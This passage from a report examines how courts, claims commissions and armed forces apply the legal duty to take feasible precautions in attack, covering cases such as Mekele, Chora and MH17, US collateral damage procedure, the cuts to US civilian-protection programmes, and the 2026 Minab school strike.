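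The Commission required "clear and convincing" evidence, yet it never named a particular precaution that Eritrea could have taken before the bombing but did not. Eritrea's failure to investigate afterward cannot have caused the bombing, although it suggests that the air force cared little about accuracy. One possible precaution was a different route. Eritrea had sent all four aircraft over densely populated districts so that the sun would be behind them, and the Commission recorded this without ruling on it. Another was to check where the first bombs had landed before sending the fourth aircraft. The flight from Asmara, Eritrea's capital, took 20 to 25 minutes, so the third pilot could have returned before the fourth took off.

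Other claims in the same award failed for lack of proof. Adigrat, for example, was full of military installations, and Ethiopia could not show that Eritrea had aimed its bombs and shells at unlawful targets there. In Mekele, by contrast, Eritrea had admitted one of the strikes, and nobody suggested that Ayder contained a military target.

### Criminal investigations and trials

Criminal courts cannot fill gaps in the evidence as freely, because the prosecution must prove an individual's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. From 1992 to 1994, Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him in 2003 of crimes that included spreading terror among civilians, and in 2006 its appeals chamber raised his sentence from 20 years to life. The underlying offence was attacking civilians "wilfully", which the trial judges read to include recklessness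 but not mere negligence.

Precautions therefore mattered mainly as evidence of Galić's state of mind. The prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed the victim was a combatant. It could do so largely because the sniping and shelling had lasted almost two years, with many survivors and United Nations observers as witnesses, so accident could not plausibly explain all of it.

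The tribunal was less willing to infer guilt from where shells landed in a single operation. Its trial chamber convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina in 2011, partly because it reasoned that shells landing more than 200 metres from a military target could not have been aimed at it. The appeals chamber found no evidence for the 200-metre figure and acquitted him the next year by three votes to two.

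No case followed from NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which killed roughly 500 civilians. A committee reviewed the campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor and recommended in June 2000 that she not open an investigation. According to Nasu's *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, the prosecutor was looking for credible evidence tending to show that crimes may have been committed. The committee called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". It reasoned that a few failures did not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they had worked in a very high percentage of cases.

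The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying above 15,000 feet to stay out of reach of air defences, even though pilots might not be able to identify targets by eye from that height. NATO bombed a refugee convoy near Djakovica, killing more than 70 people. The committee thought an earlier look from lower altitude could have helped the crews, but it did not find enough recklessness to support criminal charges. NATO also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence officials misidentified the building. The committee blamed neither the crew nor senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information.

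A high success rate may show that the general system was sound, but it does not show whether somebody skipped an available check before a particular strike. NATO had also answered the prosecutor's questions only in general terms, and the committee relied mostly on public sources. The committee did not hold this against NATO, even though it was only advising on whether to investigate. A court could not convict a pilot because an alliance withheld documents, but the committee was not deciding guilt, and, as Nasu notes, the tribunal had ruled that states must comply with its requests for information. The committee's report is therefore poor evidence that NATO took every feasible precaution.

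### Human rights courts

The European Court of Human Rights hears claims against states, including claims by individuals, and need not find anyone guilty of a crime. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005) it considered Russia's bombing of the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt in February 2000. After fighters moved into the village, Russian aircraft dropped unguided 250 and 500 kilogram bombs on it while it was full of civilians. Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces died as the family tried to leave.

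Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency, so the court applied the right to life as it would in peacetime. But it borrowed the wording of Article 57 and asked whether the authorities had taken all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods. The judges accepted that the fighters' presence justified some use of force. But the army had expected the fighters to come to the village, and had neither warned the residents nor evacuated them before using such weapons. Russia did not disclose the operation's plan, orders or log entries, or any evidence of what its commanders had done to assess the danger to civilians. The court held that Russia had violated the right to life.

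Germany fared better over an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan on 4 September 2009. Taliban fighters had seized two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in a river. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb them. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers first to scatter the crowd, but Klein declined. An informant had repeatedly assured the Germans that only insurgents were present, but villagers had come to collect fuel, and dozens of civilians died.

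German prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010 because Klein had believed there were no civilians at the site. Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons, also sued for compensation, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim on 6 October 2016, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany*. The court held that the German law on compensation for official misconduct did not cover military operations abroad. It added that Klein had in any case not breached any duty, since he had used the reconnaissance available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were there.

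According to the extracts in the ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights only that Germany had failed to investigate the strike effectively. The court therefore did not decide whether Klein should have accepted the pilots' offer. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), it found no violation, partly because investigators had established the facts reliably enough to judge whether the use of force was lawful. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), the Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR expressed disappointment but welcomed the finding that Germany had a duty to investigate.

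The European Court of Human Rights came much closer to a ruling on precautions in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025). The case partly concerns Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The court held Russia responsible for violating the right to life and found that the launch had also breached the law of armed conflict. ULAG, a Ukrainian legal organisation, reports that the judges stressed the missile system's exceptional destructive power and found that nobody had met the obligation to verify the target.

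Russia stopped taking part in the proceedings in 2022. The European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025) explains that the judges relied on an international investigation and the findings of a Dutch criminal court, but still required proof beyond reasonable doubt. They also found that Russia had supplied inaccurate and fabricated information. Because the missile crew had taken no measures to verify the target, the court did not have to decide how much checking would have been enough. It left damages for a later judgment, and Russia had already said it would not pay.

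### National courts

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government of Israel* (2006), Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the policy of targeted killing of suspected militants. It refused to declare such killings either always lawful or always unlawful, and set conditions for each case. The army must have well-founded information about the person's identity and activities. It may not kill someone it could arrest, unless an arrest would put soldiers at too great a risk. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate, and an independent investigation must follow each attack, with compensation for innocent civilians where appropriate.

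These conditions come more from distinction, proportionality and Israeli domestic law than from Article 57. The requirement for well-founded information resembles a sufficiency standard, but the court left operational judgements to the commander and would ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision.

A Dutch court applied a similar test to an actual strike. In June 2007, Dutch troops and Afghan police were defending the Chora valley in Afghanistan against a large Taliban attack. Early on 17 June, aircraft bombed a walled family compound, known in Dutch records as quala 4131, three times in 33 minutes. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) reports that at least 11 civilians died. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state.

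Bamnios, in *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*, reproduces the main passages of the 2022 judgment. The Hague District Court accepted that the troops had been under extreme pressure. But the bombing was deliberate and came some hours after the fighting had subsided, so the court required the state to explain as precisely as possible why the commander had considered this compound a military target.

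The state had two pieces of evidence. A map showed enemy units near the compound about 20 hours before the bombing, and Dutch soldiers had come under fire from its direction about 15 hours before. The state conceded that the commander would have needed more recent information. It suggested that intelligence about Taliban leaders inside the compound must have existed, but could not show that it had. According to Airwars, the defence ministry said that vital evidence must have been lost or destroyed, while the victims' lawyers argued that it had probably never existed. The court did not have to choose between these explanations, because the state could not justify the attack under either.

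The court ruled that the state had violated the rule of distinction and had to pay compensation. It expressly left the separate precautions claim undecided, but its reasoning still depends partly on Article 57. The court listed the duty to verify among the requirements of distinction and noted that there was no evidence anyone had checked whether the compound was still a fighting position. The case also shows how ordinary civil law can enforce the rules of war. The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) points out that the court decided the case under Dutch tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, although the dispute was about the law of armed conflict.

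Nasu, who teaches law at the US military academy at West Point, objects that rulings like this one shift the burden of proof to the government and skew the law in favour of humanitarian protection. He notes that a joint inquiry by the United Nations and Afghanistan's human rights commission had found that the force used at Chora was not disproportionate. That finding does not resolve the issue before the court, because a proportionate attack can still hit a building that nobody had good reason to consider military. The court also did not find that the compound was civilian, only that the state had failed to rebut the claim that it was. Nasu is still right about the practical effect, because an army that had good intelligence and lost the file would be in the same position as one that never had any.

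The Netherlands did not appeal. The Dutch defence minister wrote in a 2023 letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme*, that the lack of further information had been decisive.

A second Dutch case concerns what planners should have foreseen before a 2015 air strike on an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosion killed at least 85 people, and 11 claimants, including the town's mayor, sought compensation (DutchNews, 2023). The state argued that its forces could not have known that civilians would be hit. In January 2024, the court ordered the state to support that argument with information and documents, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, took the order as a sign that the Netherlands could no longer deflect responsibility to its allies, in its statement *Court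 orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*. The government apologised in January 2026, according to NL Times' *Hawija*, but the apology does not decide whether the strike was lawful.

### Why a missed precaution is not in itself a crime

No one in these cases was guilty of a crime simply for omitting a precaution. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains no such offence. Its war crimes include intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. A planner who bombs a school, honestly but carelessly believing it is a barracks, has breached Article 57 but has not intentionally attacked a civilian object.

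Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, adds that the statute almost always defines these crimes by conduct rather than result. A terrible outcome is therefore at most evidence of what the attacker intended or knew. The court's 2024 arrest warrants for senior Russian defence officials allege attacks on civilian objects and excessive incidental harm, with no separate count for failing to take precautions.

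Commentators disagree about how far extreme carelessness can substitute for intent. After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in early 2026, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepted that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime. But it argued that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that the failures at Minab were so obvious that the planners could hardly deny having accepted the risk. An analysis in Lawfare also argued that individuals might be guilty of a war crime if they were reckless enough.

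This argument is harder to make at the International Criminal Court, which requires intent and knowledge by default. A panel of its judges held in 2009 that recklessness is not enough. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) considers a breach of the duty of precaution likely but treats the existence of a war crime as a separate question. A legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests that prosecution would be more realistic under Article 92 of the US military code, which punishes neglect of duty without proof that anyone meant to hit a school. A United Nations fact-finding mission, which is not a court, concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, although Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought it could have made a more convincing case.

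Ordinary criminal law sometimes goes further. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the passengers and crew of MH17. The court accepted that the missile crew might have mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but the men had no legal right to take part in the fighting, so the mistake was no defence. Soldiers in a state's armed forces normally have that right, so the same reasoning would not apply to them.

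Victims of a merely careless strike therefore have to seek compensation from the state. Additional Protocol I makes a state liable to pay compensation for violations, but it gives individuals no court in which to claim it. The Mekele claim belonged to Ethiopia, not to the families. The International Criminal Court can order reparations only from someone it has convicted. That leaves victims with a human rights court, if one has jurisdiction, or the courts of the attacking state. Domestic courts allowed the claim over Chora and rejected the one over Kunduz.

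### The proposal for "war torts"

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy for one version of this gap, which involves autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without further human direction. If such a weapon sank a cruise ship and nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly, no one would be criminally liable. Crootof would hold states accountable for "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of the law of armed conflict.

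Crootof's model is the history of accident law. Industrial machinery injured large numbers of strangers in the nineteenth century, and courts developed tort law to compensate them without banning the machines. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons are similarly dangerous and useful, so criminal law, which works by prohibition, is the wrong instrument. The article also argues for strict liability. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

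Strict liability would remove the main obstacle in the cases above because relatives would no longer have to prove what the commander knew or which checks were possible. The attacker would then gain nothing by withholding its files on those points. Relatives would still have to prove whose weapon caused the harm.

One objection is that states are already responsible for their violations. Crootof accepts this, but argues that the institutions for holding them to account are undeveloped. The objection that states will never agree is harder to answer. Crootof's article cites more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, few of which came into force, and an army expecting to fight has even less reason to agree.

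Nasu's principle that nobody should be reprimanded for acting within the law also counts against making a state pay for a mistake it made despite taking care, though he writes about court review in general and not about war torts. Crootof can reply that compensation need not imply blame. A rich state might also treat compensation as the price of a strike and become less careful, or a defender might put more civilians near its forces to raise the attacker's costs. A war torts system would therefore have to keep the precaution duties alongside strict liability, because compensating for a death does not make it lawful to skip a check that could have prevented it.

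### Which failures courts find, and who holds the records

The rulings differ in the law they apply and in how much the judges could learn about the attacker's decision:

| Case | Rule applied | Evidence from the attacker's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO bombing (2000) | Criminal law | General replies and public statements | No investigation |
| Galić (2003, 2006) | Criminal law | Contested at a full trial | Conviction |
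| Mekele (2004) | Precautions, as customary law | One senior officer, no pilots | Eritrea liable |
| *Isayeva* (2005) | Right to life | No operational plan, orders or logs | Russia liable |
| Targeted killings (2006) | Distinction, proportionality, Israeli law | No single strike at issue | Conditions for each attack |
| *Hanan* (2021) | Duty to investigate under the right to life | Extensive investigation files | No violation |
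| Chora (2022) | Distinction, through Dutch tort law | A map and reports of earlier fire | Netherlands liable |
| MH17 (2025) | Right to life, read with the law of armed conflict | Withdrawal from the case, false information | Russia liable |

Judges most readily find a failure when a basic step was not taken at all. The missile crew that shot down MH17 did nothing to verify its target, the Dutch had no recent information about the compound, and the Russian army bombed a crowded village without warning its residents. None of these findings required a judge to decide whether one more check would have been worthwhile after several had been made.

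Courts and claims commissions leave most choices between workable options to the commander, including the altitude of an aircraft, the type of bomb, and how much danger soldiers should accept. They also give attackers some latitude over what counts as a target. In a 2005 award, extracts of which appear in the ICRC's *Eritrea's Claims 1, 3, 5, 9–13, 14, 21, 25 & 26*, a majority of the Claims Commission accepted an unfinished power station as a lawful target because it would have supplied a naval base. But the Commission unanimously condemned attacks on a reservoir that supplied drinking water to a desert city, even though the bombs had done no lasting damage. It based that ruling on a specific ban on attacking what civilians need to survive, so feasibility was not at issue.

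Missing records protect the attacker in a criminal case, because the prosecution has to prove what an individual knew, but they can decide a claim against a state in the victims' favor, as they did over Chora and helped to do over Mekele. Nasu would prefer reviewers to look for patterns of misconduct instead of inferring a breach from one bad result, and credits the Claims Commission with that approach. But the same Commission held Eritrea liable for two bombing runs on Mekele in one afternoon. If it had required a pattern, the families in Mekele would have been left without a finding of liability, however little Eritrea disclosed.

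Courts that draw inferences against a state from missing records can be unfair to a force that acted carefully but lost its files in battle. But if courts never drew such inferences, a state would do best to write nothing down. After the Chora judgment, the Dutch defence minister promised better support for recording decisions on future missions.

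## How armed forces apply the duty, and what casualty records show

Armed forces divide the Article 57 duty into checks so that commanders do not each have to work out what it requires during an attack. They assign each check to an office and decide in advance how senior an officer must be to accept the remaining risk to civilians. The United States has published more of its procedure than most countries, and several of its allies use similar methods.

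### One target, from proposal to review

Suppose an enemy repairs missile launchers in a workshop at the edge of a town, with a clinic to the north and a block of flats to the east. This target and its figures are invented.

An analyst proposes the workshop as a target, using satellite images that are 14 months old. When American target data is old, intelligence officers should check it against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer. The newer images show a wall across the middle of the building and a new door at the southern end, where a bakery has opened and people queue each morning. The repair bay at the northern end is still a lawful target, but the planners move the aim point further north to spare the bakery.

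They also consult the no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. The clinic is on the list, so nobody may target it. The list does not rule out a strike nearby, but the planners must try to avoid damaging the clinic. The bakery is too new to appear in any database, so only the fresh images could have revealed it.

The next step is collateral damage estimation, which predicts how far the harm would spread beyond the target. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out how to do this in a 2009 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. The method has five levels, and planners can stop at the first one where no civilians or protected objects fall inside the weapon's hazard area.

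| Level | What the planners assess | Result for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's identity, and what lies within range of the weapons they might use | Clinic, flats and bakery all at risk |
| 2 | The target's size compared with the accuracy of each class of weapon | Only guided weapons remain; all three still at risk |
| 3 | Particular warheads | With a 500-pound guided bomb, the clinic is outside the hazard area |
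| 4 | Fuse, angle of approach, and shielding by other buildings | With a delayed fuse, only the bakery and one corner of the flats remain at risk |
| 5 | Expected civilian casualties | Two to six, depending on the hour |

A smaller bomb would spare the flats altogether but would probably leave the launchers usable, so the planners reject it.

At the fifth level, they multiply the floor area at risk by the number of people such buildings usually hold. The hazard area covers 400 square metres of the flats, which would hold 8 people by day (20 per 1,000 square metres) and 20 at night (50 per 1,000). The bakery holds four bakers before dawn, 12 people in the morning, and nobody after two in the afternoon. If a quarter of the people at risk would be killed or badly hurt, a strike before dawn would cause six casualties, a morning strike five, and a mid-afternoon strike two.

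The draft order schedules the attack for before dawn, because the streets are empty then. The legal adviser points out that the flats are full at that hour, and the planners move the attack to three in the afternoon. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but their advice is not binding.

Each campaign's rules determine who can approve the strike in the example, which has two expected casualties. American forces used to set a number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, above which a more senior official had to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike likely to kill 30 or more civilians went to the secretary of defense. The Defense Department removed these values from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018* reported. A strike below the cut-off could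 still be unlawful, since even one expected death can be excessive if the target has little military value. In the example, the colonel running the operation may approve only strikes with no expected casualties, so the decision goes to a general.

The general also decides against a warning, relying on the exception for surprise, because the enemy would drive the launchers away.

Ten minutes before the attack, a drone shows children playing football beside the flats. The estimate covered people indoors but could not predict passers-by. The controller tells the pilot to wait, and the bomb falls half an hour later, after the children have gone.

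After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. The first two stages establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target (Zachary Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). In the third, analysts go back through all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

This procedure has two large gaps. The 2009 method does not account for secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition inside the target. It also counts only people around the target, because it assumes the target itself is military. If nobody had noticed the bakery, the estimate for a morning strike would have been two casualties instead of five, and every later check would have relied on the wrong number.

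### The American plan of 2022 and what became of it

The US Department of Defense tried to fill such gaps with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, issued in August 2022, a year after an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise commands, a database of civilian harm, and "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets before a strike.

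In December 2023 the Department of Defense's instruction *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) made much of this standing policy. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for preventing and responding to civilian harm. By the end of 2024 the department had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to a Just Security article by a staff member at the Center for Civilians in Conflict. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that teams doing this work helped compile no-strike lists, told planners where civilians were concentrated, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

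The programme had problems before the cuts. The department's watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (its report gives both figures) and fully completed none. At least fourteen offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The department had also rejected a recommendation from congressional auditors to set performance goals and measures, so it had no agreed way to tell whether the plan reduced civilian deaths.

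In February 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth became secretary of defense, officials proposed closing the Center or shrinking it drastically. Hegseth consulted the top commanders and cut the program against their advice, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The staffing figures below come from an unreleased Pentagon report and congressional testimony, both described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

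| Part of the programme | Basis | Around the start of 2025 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center | Federal statute | 40 staff | 9 staff |
| Instruction 3000.17 | Policy, which a statute requires the department to have | In force | In force, under review |
| Steering committee | Action plan | Seven meetings held | No known meeting since December 2024 |
| Civilian harm database | Action plan | On track for October 2025 | Army ended the funding |
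| Red team training | Action plan | Running since 2023 | Army halted the funding for instructors |
| Central Command's team | Policy | 10 people | 1 person |

The instruction still exists on paper, and the Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001*, a memo from June 2026, lists it among its references. Some practical work also continued. The Center helped develop a tool that gives field commands more complete information about nearby civilians, and an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure does not show whether the assessments were correct.

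Supporters of the cuts argued that the programme restrained American forces more than the law required. The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes* called the plan and the instruction "nominally non-legal" guidance and recommended directing the effort at enemy crimes instead. Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts also carried military risks, because striking a misidentified target wastes munitions.

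Hegseth had still announced no decision on the proposals in April 2026, but offices had already stopped spending, staff had left, and one command had given up most of its civilian harm work by March 2025 without waiting for an order. The main weakness of a safeguard that rests on policy is that the organisation it restrains can quietly end it by not funding it.

Putting a safeguard into law protects it only partly. Congress had required the department by law to operate the Center and to have a civilian casualty policy. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that created the Center, and the law was still in force a year later. It probably kept the Center open, but the Center still lost three-quarters of its staff. The under secretary for policy argued that the department was complying because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed because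 the law also lists what the Center must do. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leaders they were breaking the law.

The cuts reduced what was feasible, though the duty to take feasible precautions stayed the same. A commander in 2026 could truthfully report that nobody was free to recheck a no-strike list. If feasibility depends only on the staff available that day, a government can reduce its own duty by dismissing people. A civilian law modelled on Article 57 would therefore have to require companies both to carry out checks and to maintain the capacity to do so.

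### Tighter strike rules in Afghanistan

The best evidence that stricter rules can reduce deaths comes from Afghanistan. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force there, restricted air strikes on houses where civilians might be present. The United Nations mission in Kabul counted 552 civilians killed by air strikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010.

Civilian deaths fell between 2008 and 2010 even though aircraft released about 5,000 weapons in each of those years, according to American air force statistics. The rate dropped from roughly 11 deaths to 3 for every 100 weapons. The directive's effect is hard to isolate, because tens of thousands of extra troops also arrived, which gave commanders alternatives to air power, and one or two disastrous strikes could raise a year's total considerably. The directive also applied to the whole country at once, leaving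 no comparable districts under the old rules. It did not prevent every bad decision, since Colonel Klein ordered the Kunduz strike two months after it took effect.

Many soldiers feared that restraint would get them killed. Larry Lewis, who had worked on the US military's study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, found no sign in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) that the tighter rules had led to more deaths in the force or less success. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro compared violence in Afghan districts before and after NATO-led forces harmed civilians. They found that an average incident, with two civilian casualties, led to about six additional attacks in the district over the next six weeks. If that is right, some precautions protect soldiers as well as civilians, which weakens the usual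 reason for calling them infeasible. However, the study measured the effects of harming civilians and did not test the directive itself.

The rules loosened again in 2017. Neta Crawford, a political scientist who studies the costs of America's wars, reported in 2020 that civilian deaths from international air strikes had risen by 330% between 2016 and 2019, from about 130 to about 550 on the United Nations' figures. The number of weapons released rose even faster, from about 1,300 to about 7,400, so deaths per weapon fell. The looser rules may have increased deaths mainly by allowing more strikes, rather than by reducing the care taken in each one. Deaths per weapon is a crude measure of care, though, because it counts a bomb dropped on a mountain the same as one dropped on a village.

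### Mosul and Raqqa

Many civilians can die even when the attacker has an elaborate procedure, as happened in the battles for two cities held by Islamic State (IS). Iraqi forces retook Mosul between October 2016 and July 2017, with air support from an American-led coalition. In December 2017 the Associated Press compared morgue records with the databases of monitoring groups and estimated that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians had died. It attributed at least 3,200 of these deaths to Iraqi and coalition bombardment. The coalition acknowledged responsibility for 326 deaths at that time.

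Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham (2018) instead surveyed about 1,200 households in 40 parts of Mosul. The families reported 505 deaths from violence during the occupation and the battle, and blamed air strikes for 201 of them. Surveys can include deaths that no morgue recorded, but they miss families in which everyone was killed and families who never came back. Relatives also cannot reliably tell whose aircraft dropped a bomb, or whether the pilot could have known that people were inside.

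The cause is better known for one strike. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on two IS snipers on a building in the al-Jadida district. More than 100 civilians sheltering in the building died. The American investigation concluded that the bomb alone would have damaged only part of the building, and that it had set off explosives placed there by IS. Local people disputed that IS had placed explosives there. If the investigators were right, the planners chose a fairly small weapon but did not foresee a danger that the estimation method leaves out.

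Amnesty International and Airwars investigated the coalition's four-month assault on Raqqa, Syria, which took place in 2017. They visited more than 200 strike sites, interviewed over 400 people, and concluded in 2019 that coalition bombardment had killed more than 1,600 civilians. The coalition then acknowledged about a tenth of that number. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, later examined decisions made long before any individual strike, including the choice to encircle the city. Encirclement made it harder for civilians to leave, and no choice of fuse in a later strike could have fully made up for that.

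For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had reported deaths there. This let them estimate how often strikes killed civilians. Most investigations can't provide that rate because they start with victims and look for the strike that killed them. Khan and Gopal found that one strike in five had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied about one in 157. The gap is strong evidence that reviews after strikes were failing, which would have made it hard for the coalition to correct the precautions that led to its mistakes.

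None of this shows how many people the precautions saved. We can't compare the battle of Mosul with the same battle fought without the coalition's estimates, and the death toll might have been far higher without them. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The coalition allowed lower-ranking officers to approve strikes from December 2016, and deaths rose in the following months, but the fighting also moved into the crowded old streets of west Mosul during that time.

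### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Teachers had just phoned parents to fetch their children because bombs were falling on Tehran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. Cohen cites a higher figure from Iranian state media, 168 children and 14 adults.

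The physical evidence is the strongest part of the record. An analysis in Just Security identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. The building had once belonged to the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. Images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

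Most explanations of why nobody used this information come from unnamed officials. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The databases contained warnings that the information on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen's sources told him that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

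Accounts of the role of software differ but are compatible. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were citing excessive reliance on Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, along with outdated intelligence and rushed work (IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026)). Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws. Both accounts can be true because people made the mistake of expecting a program to make a check that nobody had assigned to it.

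Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If the reports are accurate, that is hard to dispute. Checking the target would have taken little effort, since recent images existed and showed the school's separate entrances. The attackers could have made time for this, although lack of time would be their main defence. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and nobody could have studied each one closely that day. But the attackers had chosen when to start the war, and a naval base does not move, so they could have compared the old and recent images beforehand or left this target for later in the week.

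It is less clear whether the 2025 cuts contributed. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the Center's work on updating no-strike lists, which colleagues already knew to be out of date. But the mistaken entry was about ten years old, so it had also gone uncorrected while the programme was growing. Current and former programme staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian casualties in Iran.

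The review after the strike also went wrong. The first two stages of the damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. One official told Cohen that a separate independent investigation had replaced it. Other sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon had still published nothing when O'Connor wrote in late November.

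The Minab strike shows how a missed check can kill, but not how often that happened. In May the head of Central Command told senators that, after more than 13,600 strikes, he knew of one incident of civilian casualties, the school. Airwars had recorded more than 300. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) notes that when a senator asked the commander about reports of 22 damaged schools, he replied that there was no way to corroborate them. The database that the Army had stopped funding could have helped to corroborate them.

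### Six wars compared

In November 2026, the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, reviewed conflicts in six places where it works: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. Its report, *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), found large-scale damage in all six to the things civilians need to live, above all energy supplies. When the power fails, water treatment, hospitals and banks soon fail as well. A collateral damage estimate can easily miss this kind of harm because it counts people near the explosion and leaves out a patient whose dialysis stops a week later.

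They also find that drones have become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of these wars, and that software now proposes targets faster than people can check them. A United Nations report supports the finding about drones in Sudan, where at least 1,390 civilians died in the conflict between January and June 2026, more than 80% of them in drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

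The review can identify recurring problems, but it was not designed to measure whether precautions work. The Council chose places where it was already helping displaced people, so wars with less civilian harm were unlikely to be included. The Council also did not compare similar forces with and without a given safeguard.

A drone can circle for hours with a camera, which should make it easier to verify a target than it is from a fast jet. The Sudan figures give the share of deaths caused by drones, but not whether the operators failed to look or saw civilians and fired anyway. McAvoy and her colleagues conclude that in many cases attackers are targeting the civilian population itself, which a better checklist would not prevent.

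## How the duty applies to military AI and to the companies that build it

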